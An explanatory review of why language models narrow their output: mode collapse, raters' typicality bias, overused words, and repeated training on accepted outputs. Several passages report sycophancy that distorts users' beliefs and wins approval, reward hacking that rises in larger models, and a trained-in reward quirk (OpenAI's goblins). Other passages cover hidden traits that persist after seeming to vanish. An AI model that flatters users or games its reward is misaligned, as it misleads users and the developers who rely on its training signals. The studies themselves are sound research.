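Some people notice excessive agreement and object to it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes participants who became sceptical of an over-agreeable assistant and trusted it less, although another participant took its change of position as a sign that their own argument was strong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also reports split opinion in online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, with about 9.5% expressing serious concerns and about 10% positive.

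Ratings from everyday use show the same tendency as most of the experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This category overlaps with sycophancy, since it includes emphatic support for users' persecution stories, but it is broader.

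A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not favour the same kind of answer as users did. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the kind that users favoured became neither much more nor much less common. The prompts and measures differed, so the comparison with users' ratings is only rough.

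Users gave lower ratings when they recognised the harm. Conversations in which users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements, and often showed signs of regret, received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received more than average, probably because those users did not realise they had been misled.

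## Do people accept familiar phrasing, and does that narrow what a model writes?

In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it kept giving nearly the same answer to a question, even at settings that should have produced variety. They blamed reinforcement learning, but later learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples. Researchers use the term mode collapse for this narrowing to a few similar answers when many different ones would do. One proposed cause is typicality bias, a tendency among raters to prefer the more predictable of two equally good texts. The evidence that raters favour predictable text is fair, though they may partly be responding to its clarity. The evidence that this preference is the main cause of mode collapse is much weaker, because models also narrow when people have little part in choosing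 their training data.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as Janus, collected the examples that made the problem well known. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often giving its next word a probability above 99%. When Janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending, that each individual must decide. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its guesses fairly evenly.

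Reinforcement learning seemed a natural explanation because it pushes a model towards whatever scores best, while ordinary fine-tuning only imitates examples. Janus's observations still held after the correction, but reinforcement learning could no longer explain them, at least as part of the model's own training. The model had instead been trained with FeedME, which comes close to a bare acceptance filter. This suggests that filtering and imitation can narrow a model without any reinforcement learning.

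It cannot prove that the filter was responsible, because the models that wrote the samples may already have been narrow. The human-written demonstrations could also have taught the model stock replies to questions that looked controversial. To isolate the filter's effect, someone would have to fine-tune one copy of the base model on the accepted samples and another on a random selection from the same candidates, and nobody outside OpenAI had the data to do that.

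A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning. The newer model's answers did not concentrate on 97, and across several prompts neither kind of training consistently made the numbers less random. The post suggests that reinforcement learning's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, may preserve variety. It also weakens one of Janus's examples, a story that kept ending with the narrator walking out, because davinci often ended the story that way too.

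The follow-up measured only how random the next word was. One commenter, who had spent hours generating poetry with both models, found text-davinci-003 far narrower and pointed out that a model can vary its words and still end every story the same way. Some narrowing is intended. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, users want it to say "probably" every time, not "yes" in four answers out of five and "no" in the fifth.

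### Evidence for typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the raters. Their example is Claude 4 Sonnet, which answered "California" 95 times out of 100 when asked to name a US state. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied lists and emojis.)

Their account starts from psychology. People come to like things they have met often (the mere-exposure effect). They also tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and they examine information less critically if it fits what they already expect. A rater comparing two sound answers might therefore lean towards the more conventional one without noticing.

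To turn this into something measurable, Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The middle term is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a base model gives to the answer. Base models learn to predict ordinary text, so a high log-likelihood means the wording is typical. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward typical wording in addition to quality.

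The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more predictable answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

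In a second check, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. The figures were lowest, at 52% to 56%, for OpenAI's human-labelled comparisons of summaries. This check did not control for correctness, so some of the agreement may arise because better answers are also more probable.

### How a preference becomes a narrower model

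The next step is to work out what training does with such a reward. Zhang and colleagues start from the same ideal solution as Shapira and colleagues, but their $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. It is therefore the inverse of the earlier $\beta$, and a small value means strong selection:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

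Substituting the reward from above splits the exponential into three factors. One of them, $e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}$, is the same for every answer to the prompt and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Another is $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. Combining it with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already in the formula gives

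$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the base model's distribution by making likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose raters consider three answers equally good, the base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and rescaling turns these into about 89%, 11% and 0.4%, so training almost eliminates the third answer even though raters liked it as much as the others.

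The rarest answer can still become as likely as the most common one, but its true reward would have to be higher by 5.4 times $\beta$, compared with 1.8 times $\beta$ if raters had no typicality bias. The sharpening therefore matters most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, stories and names.

However, the measured values of $\alpha$ cannot be put directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If all answers are $T$ tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of $0.57/T$ on the sum. With $\beta$ at 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly gives a drastic $\gamma$ of 6.7. For 200-token answers, the converted weight gives a $\gamma$ of about 1.03, which would leave the 60%, 30% and 10% almost unchanged.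 Training would still make long answers somewhat more predictable on average, but the model would be far from giving only a single answer. The conversion matters little for answers of only a token or two, so the sharpening could be strong there if raters' preference is equally strong.

Fine-tuning on accepted answers involves no $\beta$, but the same tie-breaking can happen in the filter. Suppose raters pick the best of four candidates and always settle ties in favour of the most predictable one. The 60% answer then wins whenever it appears among the four, which is 97% of the time. Real raters are much less consistent. At the strength measured on HelpSteer, choosing between two answers one standard deviation apart in predictability would shift an even mix to about 59% for the more predictable answer and 41% for the other.

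### Is it familiarity that raters like?

A base model gives low probability to odd phrasing, but also to typing errors, garbled grammar and sentences that do not follow from one another. Raters who mark answers down because such errors make them unclear would produce a positive $\alpha$ even if they had no preference for conventional phrasing. Matching answers on correctness does not rule this out, because one of two equally correct answers can still be better organised, more complete or closer to what the user asked for.

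Length is another possible explanation, because raters tend to prefer longer answers and short texts can score as less predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that their measure of predictability at first scored a story consisting only of the word "Silence" as highly unpredictable, because the opening words of a text are hard to predict and a short text has few later words to bring down its average unpredictability. Including the writing prompt fixed most of this. Zhang and colleagues' measure also takes the prompt into account, but their regression does not hold length constant.

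The correctness ratings could also bias the result the other way. If smooth wording makes an answer seem more accurate, as the psychology research suggests, raters would also have given it a higher correctness score. Matching answers on that score would then hide part of the raters' bias toward smooth wording.

The derivation also assumes that the reward rises linearly with log-likelihood, even for the most predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the range. If raters dislike garbled text and are otherwise indifferent, a straight line fitted to their choices will still slope upwards. Filtering by those preferences would remove the strangest candidates but would not push the rest towards cliché.

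Janus also observed that text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers looked unrelated to that of davinci, which gave 42 a slightly higher probability than other numbers. This is hard to explain by sharpening alone, because raising probabilities to a power never changes the order of equally good answers, so the base model's most probable number should stay the most probable. The comparison is imperfect because, as commenters on the follow-up pointed out, text-davinci-002 was built on a different base model, code-davinci-002.

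### "Delve" and other overused words

Readers often recognise a chatbot's writing by words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters might be partly responsible. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the fully trained Instruct model, continue the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. It used "nuanced" more than eighty times as often, although the base model used that word only once or twice. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

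The Instruct model differs from the base model in several kinds of training, so this comparison cannot show that human preferences caused the increase. To test that explanation experimentally, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts. They selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that contained many of the favoured words and one that contained few, and left out versions with the most notorious words, including "delve". They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 choices after excluding careless ones.

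Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each participant made up to 20 choices and each pair received about 135. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and chance could plausibly explain it. The paper also reports the second analysis as highly significant because its test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.

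Even if the preference is real, keeping the better of two answers once could not explain a thirtyfold increase in "underscore", because it can at most double how often anything appears. A preference this small would need repeated or much stronger selection to have such an effect, or a training method that exaggerates it, as reward models do with formatting.

Participants chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, so the finding is tentative. They suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" did in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), in which 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without such words. If readers tire of a word once they associate it with AI, a model trained on one year's ratings could learn habits that annoy its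 users a year later.

It is not clear why raters would like these words. They may skim unfamiliar text and treat a scholarly word as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Some commentators suggest the words are ordinary in the English of the countries where raters live, but Juzek and Ward say later research has not confirmed this.

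Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, does not explain words like "underscore" well. The base model rarely wrote "underscore", and sharpening its distribution should generally make rare choices rarer. Raters can find a word familiar even if it is improbable under a base model, so familiarity to raters and probability under the model need to be measured separately.

Recurring names in fiction suggest that a model's writing can narrow without human raters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, recurred across 20 models and 44,782 stories. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. They also report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, stories about a man called Elias and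 a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the fine-tuning data of an open model. That model could have learned the pattern by imitating those examples.

### Optimisation can narrow a model by itself

Training against a reward can reduce variety even if the reward is unbiased. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that a model trained only to maximise reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Although the scores differ only slightly, the model would maximise its reward by giving the first answer every time.

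Adding a penalty for straying from the starting model prevents this extreme but preserves some of the starting model's imbalance. When the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 1, the trained model's probability for each of two answers is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by the share of people who prefer that answer. If the starting model splits 90% to 10% and people favour the rarer answer by 60% to 40%, the trained model still gives the common answer 86% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the starting model's influence but exaggerates differences in reward. When $\beta$ is 0.01 and 51% of people prefer one answer, an even split in the starting model becomes about 98% to 2% in the trained model.

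Xiao and colleagues found that such imbalances are normal. When they drew two answers from Llama 2 7B, the model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because each added word lowers an answer's probability.

When answers earn exactly equal rewards, Xiao and colleagues' formula leaves the 60%, 30% and 10% in the earlier example unchanged, whereas typicality bias sharpens them. An experiment could therefore distinguish the two accounts by measuring how much a model narrows among answers that raters score equally.

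### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning need not make models repetitive, although the text-davinci-002 episode might suggest that it does. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. A looser version uses the average similarity between answers instead. For the answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, $C$ is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and sharpening with $\gamma = 3$ raises it to 0.80. The effective number of answers, $1/C$, falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

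They prove that a model's collision probability cannot differ much from that of its target $p$, the distribution that the training examples come from, once the model $q$ has learned the target well:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The divergence on the right is the part of the fine-tuning loss that better learning can remove. As it approaches zero, the gap in variety must also approach zero.

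Their experiments support this. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people answering three large social surveys. After fine-tuning on enough survey responses, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with less variety than human solutions and others with more, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

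These examples came from people and had not passed through an acceptance filter. If raters have already removed the unusual candidates, a model that learns the accepted set perfectly will be just as narrow as that set. The finding shows that fine-tuning does not inherently narrow what a model writes, but it is not evidence that the filter preserves variety.

Experiments on real training pipelines also suggest that the choice of examples affects how varied a model's output is. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 along three training routes. In the Think route, the model first learned to imitate reasoning written by only two other models. The Instruct route continued from that point with examples from more varied sources, and RL-Zero skipped both fine-tuning and preference training. The table shows how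 much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Route | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety on the Think route came from copying two models, which doesn't require a human preference for familiar text. Broader examples then restored some variety on the Instruct route, even though it started from the narrowed model. The routes differ in more than their sources, so Karouzos and colleagues say only that where variety is lost varies with the data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu on other models, in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it.

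Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers, but on a programming test only 38% did. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models both lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety and won only about half of its comparisons. A filter that improves stories may therefore make them more alike even if no rater wants them to be.

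The narrowing was also mostly in meaning rather than wording. The trained models' stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but the stories were more alike. Counting repeated phrases in an accepted set could therefore miss most of the narrowing.

### Does a model that writes predictably also prefer predictable text?

If training made models favor predictable writing, using those models as filters would reinforce that predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for such a preference in two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The model from each stage wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

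The writing did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those of the OLMo-2 base model, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. Nearly all of the change happened during fine-tuning, before preference training.

The judging hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit on the increase at about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The judges were small models, so the result doesn't show how larger models behave or what people prefer. It does show that a model's predictable prose is poor evidence of what the model would select as a filter.

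When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check. One Zephyr model preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time. A developer who used that judge to select creative writing could have accepted incoherent text over coherent stories.

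## What happens when accepted outputs train one model after another?

Once a developer fine-tunes a model on accepted answers, that model can write the next set of candidates. If raters keep the same tastes, even a mild preference can compound from round to round. In theory, enough rounds leave only the answers that raters like best. In the experiments, however, traits seldom grow when models simply copy one another, and the clearest cases of growth involve automatic rewards or fixed rules, not human raters.

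### A small preference over ten rounds

In the earlier example, 30% of candidates sounded confident, and raters accepted 50% of those but only 35% of the hedged ones. One round raised the confident share to 38%. Suppose the next model reproduces its accepted set exactly, and raters go on accepting the two kinds of answer at the same rates. Each round then multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 0.50/0.35, or about 1.43, so the share $p_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

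$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{0.30}{0.70}\left(\frac{0.50}{0.35}\right)^{t}$$

The share reaches about 72% after five rounds and 94% after ten. No single round adds more than 9 percentage points, so a developer who compares each model only with the one before it might never see an alarming change.

The calculation assumes perfect copying, unchanging raters and prompts, and no other training data. It also assumes that the two acceptance rates stay fixed, which is doubtful because each rate is an average over correct and wrong answers, and the filter also changes the proportion of each. The table compares fixed rates with the three explanations given earlier for the gap in acceptance. Those three cases assume that every new model reproduces the accepted set's tone and its mix of correct and wrong answers.

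| Assumption | Confident after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates stay fixed | 38% | 72% | 94% |
| Raters like the tone | 38% | 51% | 71% |
| The tone accompanies quality | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| The tone hides faults | 38% | 32% | 30% |

In the last three rows, at least 97% of the answers are correct after five rounds. If a confident tone only hides faults, it loses its advantage once few faults remain, and the share of confident answers returns to its starting level. If raters like the tone for its own sake, it keeps spreading, but more slowly than the simple calculation predicts.

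Real models probably fall between these rows and the first. A model can easily copy a tone, but fine-tuning on correct answers does not make it correct on every new question. If the next model copies the tone but barely improves in accuracy, the acceptance rates stay close to their original values and the first row is the better guide. Raters' tastes can also change, as Juzek and Ward suspected when participants avoided the word "nuanced".

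### Why repeated selection maximises what raters like

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the generator produces $K$ candidates and a rater picks one, with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, a number for how much raters like the output. The next model learns the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly and produces the next candidates. As $K$ grows, one round changes the probability of an output $x$ to

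$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the same weighting as in reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model. After $t$ rounds the weights are $e^{t\,r(x)}$, so repeated filtering gives the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens every round, even if nobody builds a reward model. The confident-tone example with fixed acceptance rates is the special case in which the reward for confident answers is higher by $\ln(0.50/0.35) \approx 0.36$.

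Price's formula shows why the reward must rise. Take the weight $e^{r}$ itself as the trait. Its covariance with the weight is then just its own variance, which cannot be negative. For any number of candidates $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$E_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; E_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the first model's reach. The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing, and the variance must shrink with them. In the limit, every output has the maximum reward.

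Some variety can survive, because outputs that tie exactly for the highest reward keep their original proportions. But with many candidates, 100 rounds amplify even a 51% preference to about 98%, as much as a single run of reinforcement learning with a very weak penalty did in the earlier example.

The proof applies to whatever raters respond to, which may not be what the developer wanted. Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image generator trained on ten classes of picture, such as planes and cats. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and an automatic filter kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier recognised with high confidence. The reward was not defined in terms of class, but the classes became increasingly unequal over ten rounds because the classifier was more confident about some than others. The experiment involved neither text nor human raters.

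### Fresh data and diluted data

Developers usually mix accepted outputs with other data, which changes the outcome. Suppose half of every training set is human-written answers, 30% of which sound confident. With the fixed acceptance rates from the example, the confident share settles at 39% instead of approaching 100%. If human-written answers are only a tenth of each set, it settles at 79%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a mixture still raises the average reward above its starting level and can also keep the model near the reference data. If accepted outputs make up less than $1/K$ of each training set, the divergence from the reference data stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds follow. With four candidates ($K = 4$) and one-sixth accepted outputs, that limit is 0.92. When the researchers replaced two-thirds of the training images with real ones, the classes stayed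 roughly equal, and the reward rose for a while before levelling off.

The real data must keep its share of the training data in every round. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that keeping the original data and adding each new accepted set to it does not stop the spread of outputs from shrinking towards zero, at least in a simplified model where outputs follow a bell curve and a filter keeps those nearest to a target. The spread shrinks quickly at first and then slowly, as the original data becomes an ever smaller part of the total. Without selection, the same policy preserves most of the spread.

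Raters also disagree with one another. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a second group of raters with different tastes, such as people a company sends to sabotage a rival's training data. The outcome again depends on a covariance. If the outputs that the second group likes tend to please ordinary users too, users' average reward keeps rising. If the two groups' tastes conflict, the reward may fall or oscillate, and adding real data does not guarantee a recovery. The mathematics does not depend on the second group's motives, so it should also apply to a minority of honest raters with unusual tastes.

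### When exposure changes what people like

All of these proofs assume that each rater's tastes stay the same, but people who read a model's answers every day may come to like that style. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe users' tastes by a list of numbers $w$ and an output's features by a similar list $\varphi(x)$. The reward is high when the two lists point in the same direction. After each round, tastes move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

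$$w_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,w_t + \kappa\,E_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)]$$

Here $\kappa$ is the speed at which tastes adapt. The model moves towards what users like while users move towards what the model produces.

When the model trains only on accepted outputs and users' tastes can change, every possible output has an apparently stable outcome in which the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it. An output will take over if it has distinctive features and a large enough early lead in both the model and users' tastes. The model may therefore end up producing something other than what users would have preferred at the outset. If tastes are fixed, the first model's highest-reward outputs always take over eventually.

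Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the users initially preferred cats. When 90% of the images in each training set were real, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

The experiment supports the claim that early tastes can decide the outcome, but it gives little evidence about the effect of exposure. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and a similar test by Ferbach and colleagues showed that a fixed taste for airplanes would have filled the model's output with airplanes anyway. Wei and colleagues also report that the overall pattern was the same when they changed the speed of adaptation.

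Their proof that enough reference data leads to a single outcome is also much narrower than the experiment. At the strength of preference they used, the proof holds only if accepted outputs make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the training data, whereas the experiment used 10%. The researchers say that the constants in the proof describe the worst case, so the stability they observed is encouraging evidence but does not follow from the theorem. The model's central assumption, that people come to like what they see more often, also needs testing with real users. Users irritated by an overused word would come to like it less.

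### Copying without selection

Traits can also change without a filter. Each training set is a finite sample, so a rare feature can go missing by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, distinguishes this process, called drift, from selection. Under drift, a feature's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but a feature missing from one training set may be lost for good. A phrase found in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 100 answers, and almost no chance of being absent from a set of 1,000. Drift is therefore far more likely to eliminate rare phrasing than a common trait such as a confident tone.

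*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) compared drift with an extreme form of selection. In each of ten generations, Le fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on text its predecessor had generated. With no filter, the training text kept 59% of its original coverage of less common words. Keeping a random half of the samples gave almost the same result, 57%. Keeping the half to which the model assigned the highest probability left only 5%, and the model's output contained 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

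A filter like this resembles typicality bias among raters, but is much stronger. It always keeps the more predictable text, whereas the raters studied by Zhang and colleagues only tended to prefer it, so their preference would presumably narrow a model more slowly. Selecting for less predictable text also has a drawback. When Le used a filter that favoured samples with rare words on a simpler model, more of the rare words survived, but the model became worse at predicting human text because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

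Behavioural traits mostly do not grow from one model to the next without selection. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further). They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and pessimism about the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the outputs of the model with the trait, had the copy write new outputs, and repeated the process without selecting among the outputs. A language model scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as growth.

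The traits usually persisted or faded. With enough examples, one trait lasted 20 cycles without growing. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew in one set-up that began with 24 examples, but faded to almost nothing when the researchers used 26. It never grew again when they repeated the original run ten times with different random numbers. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model in the chain.

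These results do not contradict Ferbach and colleagues' proof. If every output enters the training data, the covariance between the trait and acceptance is zero, so the theory predicts that selection will not increase the trait. Roe and colleagues mainly show that copying alone is rarely enough to increase it.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports a similar fading for a hidden trait. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls and passed it down ten generations through sequences of numbers. A filter allowed only digits and punctuation, so it could not have selected text about owls. The last generation showed no sign of the preference when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was empty. But when the researchers took the changes training had made inside that model and applied them to the original model, the preference appeared even with an empty prompt.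 A trait that seems to have vanished in one test may therefore still be present in the model.

Unselected copying can still do harm. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when models were trained repeatedly on synthetic text, a gender gap in how well they identified people's occupations from biographies generally widened. The gap widened before their scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. In Price's full equation, this could be a transmission effect. A model that repeats the same kind of copying error can push a trait steadily in one direction, even if no filter does.

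### Adding a preference to the loop

Roe and colleagues also ran a version that used direct preference optimization. In every pair of answers, the chosen one came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original model. This fixed rule was meant to imitate users who consistently favour the latest model, and no person compared the answers.

When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, traits often grew stronger. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone increased over several cycles and became extreme in some runs. This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model. A likely reason is that a restarted model only has to change as much as its predecessor did, whereas a continuing model starts with those changes and is trained further in the same direction.

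The growth usually damaged the writing as well. In one run without preferences, the most superstitious model answered mainly with strings of emojis. In the preference runs, the sentences became very short, but the answers stayed fairly coherent, so people would be more likely to keep using such a model. Roe and colleagues say user feedback could plausibly strengthen sycophancy this way, but they did not include it in the preference runs.

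*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested sycophancy under a more realistic filter, but for only one round. The researchers first trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, which made them confirm wrong answers too. With the reward-model filter described earlier, sycophancy then rose in 18 of 20 runs, and by 1.5 percentage points on average. When models trained on a single answer per prompt with no selection, sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points. This suggests that selection caused the increase, although the comparison is imperfect because the unselected answers were always the model's most probable ones.

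The filter may not have caused the apparent drop in faults. Reward hacking fell by an average of 6.2 points with the reward model, a change that could be due to chance, and by 7.1 points in the same control, with no selection. The researchers attribute most such effects to training on the model's own outputs, whichever ones a filter picks.

Model size also mattered. Methods that had reduced reward hacking in most runs with smaller models increased it in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. A developer who measures a filter's effect on one generation therefore cannot assume the filter will have the same effect on a larger successor.

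None of these experiments tested human selection of text over repeated rounds of training. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the selection, but with images and automatic rewards. Roe and colleagues repeated the training on text, but without anyone selecting among the outputs. The reward-model experiment involved selection among text answers, but only for one round. A direct test would have people filter a language model's answers for several rounds, and would compare the resulting models with a second line trained on a random selection of the same candidates.

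### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case from a commercial product began with a reward for playfulness. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its responses asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

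Employees and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions called for a playful, wise mentor who did not take serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. If the increase had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

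The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but not why goblins became more common with successive models. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

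The filter here was this reward signal, not a human reviewer. OpenAI had wanted playful language, and creature metaphors scored high on its measure of playfulness. Comparing outputs for the same task ruled out differences between tasks as the explanation, but it did not establish that the words themselves earned the reward, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Training would have made mentions of goblins more common in either case.

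The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI next asked why the habit also appeared outside it. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit had apparently carried over from the Nerdy instructions to others.

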